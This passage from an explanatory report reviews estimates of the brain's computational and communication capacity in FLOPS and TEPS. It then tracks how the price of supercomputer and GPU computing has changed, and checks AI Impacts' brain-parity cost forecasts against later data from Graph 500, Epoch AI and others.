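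The limit method uses physics to find a maximum. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Turning this into a limit on FLOPS requires an assumption about how many bits the brain must erase to do the work of one operation. Carlsmith did not consider the argument airtight, but he thought the FLOPS required were unlikely to exceed the limit. Emulating the brain's chemistry could still require more FLOPS, since a computer would have to calculate much of what molecules do without any computation.

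Carlsmith also briefly discussed a fourth method, based on communication within the brain. Overall, he thought 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and he warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. In a 2017 study, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe and manipulate as much as they liked. The methods revealed some structure but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. With so little evidence, experts' estimates of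 the brain's computation depended on their starting assumptions. Some assumed that simple models of neurons were adequate until someone showed otherwise, while others assumed that the biological detail mattered. Carlsmith suspected that the experts he had interviewed leaned towards low estimates.

Carlsmith's central range covers four orders of magnitude, compared with sixteen for AI Impacts. At Grace's rate of progress, the narrower range reduces the uncertainty from 64 years to 16. Much of that reduction came from setting aside emulation. Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures fall inside Carlsmith's range, and Drexler's upper limit falls in the middle of it, so Carlsmith did not overturn the estimates of what it takes to reproduce the brain's abilities. He gave better reasons for preferring them and attached probabilities that others could use or dispute. Under those probabilities, there is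 still a real chance that the requirement is well above 10^17.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have often borrowed Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOPS. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts it but stresses that any such number is a translation, since brains work on very different principles from computers. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, also starts from 10^15 but raises it to about 3 × 10^16 for the hardest tasks, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. It allows for an error of two orders of magnitude either way. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, however, doubts that the brain gets dramatically more "thinking per FLOP" than GPT-3, and suspects the opposite.

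*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), a preprint on a brain-inspired computer design, gives much higher estimates. One method yields 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOPS and another yields 6.2 × 10^18, both in double precision (64 bits per number). The first range matches the result of multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second. That firing rate comes from the shortest pause a neuron needs between pulses, so the estimate describes a brain in which every neuron fires as fast as it can. It is better evidence about the brain's maximum capacity than about the computing needed to match a person's work.

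*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses an estimate of 10^16 and reports a range of 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature. It attributes the range to the lack of a "canonical answer" to how much computation a brain does. An estimate that includes the processing in a neuron's branches and the slower effects of glia and chemical signals is orders of magnitude higher than one that counts only the pulses between neurons.

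Which of these details matter is still a central, unresolved question, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, even though researchers have now used large clusters of graphics chips to run simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain. They also report that the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammal brains are now memory and the speed at which parts of the computer can exchange data, and no longer raw processing power.

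## How much does the brain communicate, and what would matching it cost?

An estimate in FLOPS leaves out the work of moving data to where a computer needs it. In May 2015, AI Impacts tried to account for this work with its most original estimate, which compares how fast brains and computers pass signals between their parts. *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) puts the brain at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS and the cost of matching it at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. The staff knew of no earlier estimate of the brain's total communication. They expected the price to fall below $100 an hour, about what a well-paid person costs, in seven to fourteen years.

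### A timed search

TEPS comes from the Graph 500, a ranking of supercomputers that first appeared in 2010. The best-known ranking, the Top 500, measures FLOPS. The organizers of the Graph 500 thought that existing tests gave buyers no useful information about work that involves a lot of data and little arithmetic.

The computer generates a long list of random links, or edges, and builds them into a network, or graph. It picks 64 starting points at random and runs a breadth-first search from each, finding every point one edge away, then two edges away, and so on until it has reached everything it can. The score is the number of edges divided by the time, so a search that covers 16 million edges in a tenth of a second scores 160 million TEPS. In a large supercomputer the graph is too big for one processor to hold, so neighbouring points are often stored in different parts of the machine, and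 following an edge between them means sending a message.

A brain cannot run this test, but it is a network of neurons joined by synapses, so AI Impacts asked how many synapses carry a spike (a neuron's electrical pulse) each second. The comparison is imperfect because a computer can search many different graphs, and nobody knows how to use a brain so flexibly. AI Impacts suggested reading the result as the minimum number of signals a second that a computer would have to pass to simulate a brain's neurons, connections and spikes.

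### Why count signals?

AI Impacts argued that communication limits large computers. Doubling the number of processors more than doubles the number of connections they need to exchange data quickly. The staff had the impression that in many applications, moving data already cost more than operating on it. The brain is a very large computer, so it may face the same limit.

The brain also uses a substantial share of its energy on communication. Using a 2003 study by Lennie of the brain's energy budget, AI Impacts estimated that at least 10% goes on sending signals along axons, the fibres that carry spikes from one neuron to another. The brain would presumably not have evolved to use that much energy on communication if communication were not valuable. But with a share of 10%, the bottleneck could easily be something else. Carlsmith took a larger figure from the same study, which is that ordinary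 signalling by neurons uses over half of the neocortex's energy. About half of that keeps neurons at the voltage they need to fire, which is necessary for both computation and communication. The energy figures therefore don't show whether computation or communication limits the brain.

The most practical reason was that spikes are easier to count than computations. Nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its calculations, which is partly why estimates in FLOPS differ by sixteen orders of magnitude. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals, and their information content is fairly easy to measure. Counting them also gives an estimate that is largely independent of Moravec's and Kurzweil's methods. AI Impacts added that custom chips can speed up a particular calculation enormously, so forecasts based on ordinary computers give dates that are too late. It expected custom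 hardware to help communication less, but had not investigated this.

Even if communication does limit the brain, AI Impacts acknowledged that a machine with a different design might have a different bottleneck.

### Counting the spikes

The estimate multiplies the number of synapses by how often an average neuron fires:

TEPS ≈ number of synapses × average spikes per second

AI Impacts used estimates of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. The low figures give 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS and the high ones 6.4 × 10^14, which is 36 times as much. Most of that spread comes from the firing rate, which varies by a factor of 20, while the number of synapses varies by less than a factor of two.

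AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* bases its estimate on "two relatively weak lines of reasoning". One uses Lennie's comparison of the energy the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) uses for spikes with the energy each spike uses. This implies that an average neuron there fires about 0.16 times a second, as AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) explains. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy, so neurons elsewhere probably fire more often. If energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate, the average for the whole brain is 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44, or 0.29 spikes a second. AI Impacts thought the cortical rate was unlikely to be much above one spike a second, which would give a whole-brain average of 1.8.

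The other argument uses recordings from animals. Neurons in the visual cortex fired an average of 3 to 4 times a second in one study of cats, 9 times in an earlier one, and 14 to 18 times in macaques. These averages are probably too high, because experimenters tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which seem to be about 90% of the total. Dividing by ten to correct for this gives 0.3 to 1.8 spikes a second. The two arguments give similar results, but the visual cortex is part of the neocortex, so the recordings are weak evidence about the rest of the brain. AI Impacts also found popular sources that gave rates of up to 200 spikes a second, the rate Kurzweil used. It gave them little weight because they cited no references and disagreed with one another.

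The lower limit of 0.1 is well below 0.29, AI Impacts' best figure for the whole brain. Someone who accepts the energy argument could use 0.29 and get a much narrower range of 52 to 93 trillion TEPS.

Even that estimate may be too high. It assumes that an average synapse carries signals as often as an average neuron fires, which is wrong if the neurons with the most synapses fire unusually often or rarely. AI Impacts thought the neocortex holds at least a third, and perhaps most, of the brain's synapses, and its neurons seem to fire about half as often as the average.

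### Is a spike like a step in a search?

AI Impacts counted signals between neurons but not within them, and accepted that its count might be too low as a result. It expected the bottleneck to be long-distance communication, and its impression was that essentially all of this happens between neurons.

It also assumed that a computer can replace one spike by following one edge. A spike might carry more information than that if its exact timing matters, but doubling the number of distinguishable moments at which a neuron could fire would add only one bit per spike. One staff member expected the difference to be less than a factor of two, though nobody had checked.

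The computer's side of the comparison is more of a problem, because a machine's TEPS score probably overstates how well it would simulate a brain. The Graph 500's June 2025 list includes a Chinese machine, a version of the Tianhe Exa-node Prototype, that scored 1,055 GTEPS with only 64 processor cores, or over 16 billion edges per core per second. A core takes only a few billion steps a second, so it can hardly be following each edge separately. Search programs save time by no longer checking the edges into a point once one edge has reached it. The score still counts the skipped edges, but a simulated brain would have to deliver every spike.

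The brain's network also differs in shape from the test graphs. In 2015 the largest test graphs had about 2 trillion points with an average of 32 links each, while the brain has about 100 billion neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 links each. AI Impacts argued that this difference matters less than it seems, because the same network can be described in more than one way. For example, ten connected points with ten links each behave much like one point with about ninety links. It thought the total number of links mattered most, and that search time should grow only slightly faster than that number. The brain might even be easier to search than a random graph if more of its connections are local.

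The brain, though, has far more edges than the graphs in the tests. A graph with 2.2 trillion points and 32 links per point has about 35 trillion edges, since every edge joins two points. The brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses, five to nine times as many.

Later results show that scores can fall sharply as graphs grow. Graph 500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, lists an IBM machine with an NVIDIA graphics chip that scored 204 GTEPS on a graph of 67 million points but only 41.7 GTEPS on one of about a billion. AI Impacts' rule would have predicted a loss of little more than a tenth. The larger graph probably did not fit in the graphics chip's own memory. Versions of the Tianhe prototype lost only about a tenth between graphs of 134 million and a billion points, so the loss depends on the machine and its software, and a high score on a small graph is weak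 evidence of performance on a brain-sized one.

### The price of a billion TEPS

To find out what this much communication costs, AI Impacts staff searched for the prices of the top eight machines on the November 2014 Graph 500 list. They found five prices, mostly from second-hand sources, and set out the calculation in *The cost of TEPS*.

The calculation for Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, shows the method. Sequoia cost about $250 million, or $5,704 an hour over five years (about 43,800 hours). It drew 7,890 kilowatts, which adds $395 an hour at five cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is $6,098 an hour for 23,751 GTEPS (billion TEPS), or $0.26 per GTEPS-hour.

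| Machine | GTEPS | Price (millions) | Hardware and electricity per hour | Cost per GTEPS-hour | Adjusted for unused cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 23,751 | $250 | $6,098 | $0.26 | $0.26 |
| K computer | 19,585 | $1,000 | $23,448 | $1.20 | $1.13 |
| Mira | 14,982 | $50 | $1,338 | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Tianhe-2 | 2,061 | $390 | $9,788 | $4.75 | $0.30 |
| Blue Joule | 1,427 | $55.3 | $1,295 | $0.91 | $0.46 |

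The last column corrects for machines that ran the test on only some of their processor cores. Tianhe-2 used 6% of its cores, so dividing the whole machine's price by its score makes its TEPS look far too expensive. AI Impacts scaled each price by the share of cores used, though it acknowledged that a supercomputer's cost isn't really proportional to its number of cores. The correction brought Tianhe-2 and Blue Joule much closer to Sequoia. The K computer, a Japanese machine that used nearly all its cores, still cost over four times as much per GTEPS-hour.

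AI Impacts chose Sequoia, even though Mira looks cheapest, because Mira's price is uncertain and Sequoia's came from the laboratory that bought it. Mira's $50 million price was a projection made by an unknown source before the machine existed. Its owner, Argonne National Laboratory, paid for it out of a $180 million grant. If Mira used up most of the grant, it cost more per GTEPS-hour than Sequoia.

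Using Mira's price instead would bring any forecast date forward by less than two years, assuming a tenfold improvement every four years. AI Impacts also left out the cost of staff, buildings and software. It had found one presentation suggesting that a large supercomputer's total cost over several years could be more than five times the price of the hardware, but it thought this surprisingly high and probably not relevant to running AI. A cost five times higher would delay the date by just under three years.

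To check whether small machines are cheaper, AI Impacts looked at an iPad 3 near the bottom of the list. It sold for $349.99 and scored 0.0304 GTEPS, which over five years also comes to $0.26 per GTEPS-hour. AI Impacts concluded that this price probably doesn't differ much between small and large machines. But the iPad can hold only a tiny graph. Matching even the low estimate for the brain would take about 590,000 iPads, and the calculation leaves out the cost of connecting them.

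At $0.26 per GTEPS-hour, matching the brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS would cost about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Even the lower figure is far above ordinary wages, although AI Impacts worked out that the highest-paid chief executives earned about $12,000 an hour. Performance was a smaller obstacle than price, since Sequoia already reached the bottom of the brain's range and the top was about thirty times Sequoia's performance.

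### Converting TEPS to FLOPS

AI Impacts also used its count of signals to estimate the brain's computation. All eight of its supercomputers also appeared in the Top 500, so the staff could compare each machine's scores on the two tests. After correcting for unused cores, they found that each machine delivered roughly 1 to 2 GTEPS per TFLOPS (a trillion FLOPS), with a median of 1.9 and a mean of 1.7.

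Dividing the brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS by the median of 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOPS gives about 9,500 to 337,000 TFLOPS, or roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS. AI Impacts used the median for this calculation but quoted the mean beside the result. Using the mean would raise both ends by about 12%, which is trivial compared with the other uncertainties.

The serious weakness is that the ratio comes from eight supercomputers, and AI Impacts said it had not investigated whether brains share it. At 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOPS, a computer can do about 530 floating point operations for every edge it traverses. Carlsmith allowed only 1 to 100 operations each time a spike crosses a synapse, and thought a similar number would cover learning. Multiplying AI Impacts' count of signals by 1 to 100 gives about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^16 FLOPS. This is close to Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17, though it isn't independent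 confirmation, since he also started from spikes crossing synapses. The comparison shows that the conversion gives a higher answer because it gives the brain as much arithmetic per signal as a supercomputer has per edge. Engineers built those machines largely for arithmetic, and much of that capacity probably goes unused during a graph search.

Carlsmith thought estimates based on communication "may well prove informative", but he had not vetted them and included them mostly to encourage further work. As he understood it, FLOPS are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling, which supports AI Impacts' reason for measuring communication.

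### How the forecast has fared

To reach $100 an hour, the price had to fall 47-fold for the low estimate of the brain's communication and 1,700-fold for the high one. AI Impacts assumed a tenfold fall every four years, so this would take about seven years (4 × log10(47) = 6.7) to thirteen years (4 × log10(1,700) = 12.9), or until about 2022 to 2028. The summary gave the upper figure as fourteen years, which would be 2029.

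AI Impacts based the four-year rate on the trend in the price of FLOPS and assumed that TEPS prices would follow it, because the Graph 500 was too new to show a trend. The benchmark's best score had risen more than a thousandfold in two years before levelling off. Some of that rise came from testing existing supercomputers for the first time. But Sequoia and Mira were both tested by June 2012 and scored higher later, so better software probably helped too. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) called the rate a "fairly wild guess" and noted that the resulting dates were later than, but close to, those implied by Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates.

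One way to check the forecast is to look at Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer made by Fujitsu. It scored 204,068 GTEPS in November 2024, according to Fujitsu (2024). Carlsmith put its cost at about $1 billion, including some related technology development. AI Impacts' method gives $0.11 per GTEPS-hour before electricity, so matching a brain would cost about $2,000 to $72,000 an hour. Fujitsu's earlier K computer cost a similar amount and scored about a tenth as much on the November 2014 list. On this comparison, a tenfold improvement took ten years instead of four.

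NVIDIA reported a newer record of 410 trillion TEPS, using 8,192 of its H100 chips at a commercial data centre in Dallas run by CoreWeave, which rents out computing. The run ranked first on Graph 500's 31st breadth-first search list, dated November 2025. Each chip contributed about 50 GTEPS. At that rate, matching the low estimate for the brain would take about 360 chips, and matching the high estimate would take about 12,800. NVIDIA claimed three times the performance per dollar of a comparable entry, but its announcement gives no prices.

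Even without a price for the H100, the result tests the forecast. Matching the low estimate for the brain would cost $100 an hour only if each chip cost $0.28 an hour, or about $12,000 over five years, including its share of the servers, network and electricity. The H100 probably costs more than that, since Carlsmith listed the V100, an NVIDIA chip two generations older, at about $10,000 on its own in 2020. For the four-year trend to have held, each H100 would have to cost only three cents an hour, or about $1,350 over five years, which is far too low to be plausible.

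The table compares the three machines. Its last row assumes $2 an hour for each H100, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Machine and list | GTEPS | Cost per GTEPS-hour | Cost predicted by the trend | Cost per hour to match a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2014 | 23,751 | $0.26 | starting point | $4,700 to $170,000 |
| Fugaku, 2024 | 204,068 | $0.11 | $0.001 | $2,000 to $72,000 |
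| H100 cluster, 2025 | 410,000 | $0.04 | $0.0006 | $720 to $26,000 |

Part of the problem seems to be the assumption that TEPS would keep pace with FLOPS. Carlsmith gives Fugaku's speed as about 4 × 10^17 FLOPS, which works out at 0.5 GTEPS per TFLOPS, about a quarter of the ratio AI Impacts had found. Fugaku could do far more arithmetic than the older machines, but its communication had not improved as much. The ratio can also change for a single machine. *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place in HPCG and Graph500 rankings* (insideHPC, 2023) reports that Fugaku scored 138,867 GTEPS in November 2023 on the same 152,064 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine). Its score rose by 47% in a year with no added nodes. The Dallas site's performance per node also rose, from about 250 GTEPS in June 2025 to about 400 in November. Some of the progress on the list therefore comes from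 better search software, which may not help a machine that runs a brain-like program.

The comparison is much more favourable for small machines. Seventeen servers like the 64-core Tianhe machine would match the low estimate of the brain on paper, and they would meet the $100 target if each cost less than about $260,000 over five years, which seems easy for a server of that size. The Graph 500 dates this machine to 2022, so the forecast, read literally, came true on time. But the machine's test graph had about 17 billion edges, roughly a ten-thousandth of the number of synapses in a brain. Storing the brain's connections at even one byte per synapse would take about 350 such servers, connected by a fast network. AI Impacts had excluded laptops because one laptop produces too few TEPS to run a brain efficiently, so large machines are the fairer test of what it meant.

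The early end of the forecast has passed without that test being met, but the later dates are still to come. At the illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the price would have to fall about sevenfold by 2029 if the low estimate of the brain's communication is right, and about 260-fold if the high estimate is right.

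## How fast was computing getting cheaper?

AI Impacts took the four-year rate in its communication forecast from its research on the price of ordinary computing. In 2015 the project estimated that computing became ten times cheaper about every four years. In 2017 it estimated that a tenfold drop had recently taken 10 to 16 years, and in 2020 its estimates were 5, 10 or 17 years, depending on the kind of arithmetic. Over a decade, the price would fall about 300-fold at the 4-year rate and about fourfold at the 17-year rate.

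### Four histories of the price of computing

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four attempts to track how much computing a dollar bought. The economist William Nordhaus published his in 2001, and Sandberg and Bostrom included theirs in their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended an older dataset to 2014. The fourth was a Wikipedia table of the cheapest hardware that could perform a billion FLOPS in various years.

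| Series | Unit | Years per tenfold gain, long run | Years per tenfold gain, recent | Origin of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard operations | 5 (since 1940) | 4 (1980 to 2001) | Largely Moravec |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 5.6 | 3.5 | McCallum |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOPS | 7.7 | No estimate | McCallum |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 5 (since 1940) | 4 (2000 to 2014) | Largely Moravec |
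| Wikipedia | FLOPS | 3.9 (since 1961) | 3 (since 1997) | Unclear |

Nordhaus's standard operation is a weighted mix of additions and multiplications, which he considered roughly equal to one instruction. AI Impacts noticed that the vertical axis of his chart seemed wrong by about seven orders of magnitude. A constant error like this changes the price at every date but not the rate of improvement.

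The recent rates agree well, but some of them share source data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Nordhaus took much of his data from Moravec's book *Mind Children*, and so did Koh and Magee, whose dataset Muehlhauser and Rieber extended. An error in Moravec's data could therefore affect both series. Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate collection of processor prices compiled by John McCallum. AI Impacts suspected that even the separate series drew on similar sources, and it put checking Moravec's data first on its list of further work.

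AI Impacts called the Wikipedia table "dubious". Many entries had no citation, and often nothing supported the claim that the listed hardware could reach a billion FLOPS. The staff spent about half an hour trying to confirm the 2015 price and failed. That price was also less than a tenth of the current prices they had found. The table had only two entries from before 1990, while Sandberg and Bostrom had hundreds, so AI Impacts used their estimate of 7.7 years (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.2) as its long-run figure for FLOPS.

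AI Impacts concluded that computing per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years over the last quarter of a century, "measured in FLOPS or ...". The evidence for MIPS was fairly good, but the only recent series for FLOPS was the Wikipedia table that the project had just rejected as a source for the long-run trend. Sandberg and Bostrom's formula offers some support for the FLOPS figure. It has FLOPS growing as MIPS to the power 0.89, so a tenfold gain in MIPS every four years implies a tenfold gain in FLOPS every four and a half.

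The trend had also never been very steady. Nordhaus found growth of about 80% a year after 1980, but less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes about nine years or more. Before the 1940s, Muehlhauser and Rieber's data imply 20 years per factor of ten, and Nordhaus's show computing getting slightly more expensive. The four-year rate describes one fast stretch, and Muehlhauser and Rieber's series had already turned down sharply in its last few years.

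### Was the trend still holding?

In November 2017, AI Impacts checked whether computing prices were still falling tenfold every four years. This takes much better data than measuring a long trend. A tenfold error hardly matters in a trend spanning 14 orders of magnitude, but at this rate prices fall only about 18-fold in five years, and a tenfold error could hide most of that.

Good data was scarce. Some sources listed a speed in FLOPS but no measurement method. Two benchmarks gave substantially different results for the same machines at different times, apparently because the benchmarks had been updated. Many published speeds were theoretical peaks, which come from a chip's specifications and are higher than real programs achieve. Prices varied between sellers and from month to month, and the staff could not find launch prices for many machines.

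AI Impacts concentrated on GPUs because they were much cheaper per FLOPS than any other hardware. It collected peak speeds and launch prices for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and for Xeon Phi processors from Wikipedia and a few other sources. The lowest price per single-precision FLOPS had fallen by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten, which implies a tenfold fall every 10 to 16 years.

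As a check, the staff used old copies of a list of the 50 best-value graphics chips from Passmark, a site that publishes results from its own speed test along with current prices. The cheapest entries appeared and vanished, which suggested errors, so the staff followed the 95th percentile. Value for money on this measure doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold in about 12. The agreement with the FLOPS-based estimate is useful because Passmark's test measures speed differently.

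Neither dataset showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017, so either computing left its old trend before 2011 or the old and new figures measured different things. AI Impacts thought differences in measurement might explain some of the gap. For example, the Wikipedia table moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips in its later years, so its trend includes the gain from switching to a better kind of chip, which a series made up only of graphics chips leaves out.

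The staff also warned about a bias in their own method. They often ran a calculation, got an unbelievable result and looked for the mistake behind it. People search less hard for mistakes behind a believable result, so the errors that remain tend to make findings look plausible. The staff knew of no good remedy except inviting others to check the work. In this case the bias may have worked against their slow result, since the established trend was much faster. But people were already saying that other trends in computing had ended, which would have made a slow result easier to accept.

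### The price of a billion FLOPS

The project's figures also imply that computing on the cheapest graphics chip cost roughly 5 cents per billion FLOPS in 2015, if the price fell steadily between 2011 and 2017. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) puts the price at about 13.5 cents at the start of 2011 and 3 cents in 2017, based on launch prices in 2019 dollars. (A note on the page gives the 2011 price per single FLOPS, but the number makes sense only per million.)

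Other hardware cost far more. AI Impacts found that ordinary processors cost at least 71 cents per billion FLOPS in 2017 and top supercomputers around $3. Cloud computing, in which customers rent machines by the hour, was about a hundred times as expensive as other options in 2015. Its price roughly halved by October 2017, falling much faster than the price of graphics chips. But AI Impacts thought hardware costs might have little influence on what cloud companies charged.

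### The 2020 estimates

Asya Bergal was the main author of the March 2020 page, which gives separate rates for three kinds of arithmetic. The price per FLOPS of graphics chips had fallen tenfold every 17 years at single precision, every 10 years at half precision, and every 5 years for half-precision fused multiply-adds, an operation that neural networks use heavily.

Bergal could use either a chip's launch price, which the manufacturer recommends when the chip comes out, or its active price, which shops charge later. For example, the Radeon HD 5850 launched at $259 but sold for $184.90 by March 2011. AI Impacts preferred active prices because they are closer to what people pay. It took 38,138 active prices from Passmark, covering 352 chips from 2011 to early 2020. To avoid brief discounts on a few cards, it removed the lowest 5% of prices in each ten-day period (30 days for half precision)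 and fitted a trend to the lowest prices that remained.

| Arithmetic | Launch prices | Active prices | 95% interval for active prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 years | 17 years | 16.3 to 18.1 |
| Half precision | 8 years | 10 years | 8.8 to 11 |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 4 years | 4.5 years | 4 to 5.2 |

The intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty because they reflect scatter in the Passmark prices but not any flaw in the dataset as a whole. The prices seemed to come from only three American retail sites, and nobody knew how many chips were available at each price or what companies paid when they bought in bulk. Bergal checked the prices against a larger dataset from Kaggle, a data-sharing site, but it listed one card as on sale in 2014, two years before the card's release.

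Cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of graphics cards in 2017 and pushed prices up, so Bergal also measured the trend to the end of 2016. At single precision, the price of computing was falling tenfold every 16 years on that trend, so the miners made little difference. For the half-precision check, the page gives both a fall of 14% a year and a tenfold fall in about eight years. One of these figures must be wrong, because a tenfold fall takes about 15 years at 14% a year.

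The lowest launch price per FLOPS at single precision had not fallen since 2017. AI Impacts offered a Facebook group of about 750 people $20 for finding a chip that cost less than 3 cents per billion FLOPS, and after two months nobody had claimed the money. Prices had also stayed flat between 2009 and 2011, so the project did not conclude that the trend had slowed.

### Multiplying and adding in one step

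A fused multiply-add calculates a × b + c in one step and rounds only once. Manufacturers count it as two operations. It suits neural networks because an artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, a number set during training, and adds up the results. If the inputs are 2, 5 and 1 and the weights are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7, three fused multiply-adds take the running total from 0 to 0.6, then 1.1, then 1.8. Training even a modest network can take quadrillions of them.

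In 2017 NVIDIA began adding circuits called Tensor Cores to its chips, which only multiply and add grids of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version multiplied two four-by-four grids of half-precision numbers and added a third. Each of the 16 results needs four multiply-adds, so a single core did 64 of them in every tick of the chip's clock. Half precision is accurate enough for much of deep learning, so developers could use Tensor Cores for it.

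AI Impacts estimated that some chips with Tensor Cores cost about a third as much per fused multiply-add as any earlier hardware. That estimate uses peak speeds, which were hard to reach in practice. Grigory Sapunov, whose blog AI Impacts cites, knew of nobody who had come close to the advertised 120 trillion FLOPS on a real task.

### Later measurements

Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, published a larger study in 2022. Epoch combined two existing datasets, covering 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted a trend to all of them instead of only the cheapest. Epoch had little confidence in the earlier estimates, and noted that AI Impacts' launch-price trend for fused multiply-adds rested on nine data points. For single precision, Epoch found a tenfold gain every 8.2 years, with a 95% interval of 7.5 to 9.0, about half the time AI Impacts had found from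 active prices.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a similar figure, 7 years per factor of ten, for 33 chips that researchers had used for machine learning. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) implies about 9 years. For the 2024 estimate, Epoch AI priced each chip at an eighth of the cost of an eight-chip server, so the price includes the connections between chips.

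Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 NVIDIA datacentre chips from 2007 to 2025, but could find launch prices for only about two-thirds of them. Half-precision speed rose 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Chip prices rose 15% a year, so speed per dollar rose only 41% a year. The prices aren't adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make speed per dollar rise a little faster.

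Epoch AI's most recent figures cover the chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, Epoch divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them, so chips that sold more count for more. On this measure, performance per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 6 years, or 4.5 to 7.5 years across the interval.

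| Source | Chips | Arithmetic | Years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Best-value graphics chips, 2011 to 2017 | Single precision | 10 to 16 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best-value graphics chips, 2011 to 2020 | Single precision | 17 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best-value graphics chips, 2015 to 2020 | Half precision | 10 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Best-value graphics chips, 2015 to 2020 | Half-precision fused multiply-add | 5 |
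| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 graphics chips, 2006 to 2021 | Single precision | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 of those, used in machine learning | Single precision | 6.9 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | NVIDIA datacentre chips, 2007 to 2025 | 32-bit, with Tensor Cores | 8.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | NVIDIA datacentre chips, 2007 to 2025 | Half precision, with Tensor Cores | 6.7 |
| Epoch AI, latest | AI chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | Adjusted for precision | 5.8 |

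### Why the answers differ

Precision matters most for AI. A chip has limited space, and manufacturers have given more and more of it to low-precision circuits. The single-precision speed of NVIDIA's chips has barely changed since 2023. According to Epoch AI, the Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, reaches 80 trillion FLOPS, less than the roughly 90 trillion of the L40, which was on sale in 2023. Some other manufacturers' chips did get faster by this measure, and AMD's MI325X reached 160 trillion in 2024. But someone who looked only at single-precision speed would think NVIDIA's chips had stopped improving.

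In its 2023 study, Epoch AI found that the average chip ran about eight times as fast at half precision with Tensor Cores as at ordinary single precision, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers. Since single-precision speed had doubled every 2.3 years, an eightfold gain equalled about seven years of progress at that rate. Our World in Data still charts single precision in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), though it warns that AI training now usually runs faster at lower precision.

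Mixing precisions can also exaggerate progress. NVIDIA has claimed a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second in 2016 to 20,000 trillion in 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues objected that the first number is for 16-bit arithmetic and the second is for 4-bit, and that the second is also doubled by a shortcut that works only if half the numbers are zero. Dividing by four for the shorter numbers and by two for the shortcut leaves a gain of about 130-fold. Epoch AI adjusts for precision by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision gets the same score as before.

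The dates matter too, because Tensor Cores improved price-performance in a single jump. Suppose price-performance normally improves tenfold every eight years, and Tensor Cores added half an order of magnitude once. A five-year period that includes the jump would then show a gain of 1.1 orders of magnitude, or tenfold every 4.4 years. An 18-year period that includes it would show a gain of 2.75 orders of magnitude, or tenfold every 6.5 years. These results are close to AI Impacts' 4.5 years for 2015 to 2020 and the 6.7 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues' data give for 2007 to 2025. The two estimates may therefore disagree mainly because they cover different lengths of time.

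Trends measured over short periods can mislead even without a new type of circuit. In the latest Epoch AI data, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, which would make a tenfold gain take about 40 years. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The data on AI Impacts' 2020 page ended in a similar slow period, at least for single precision.

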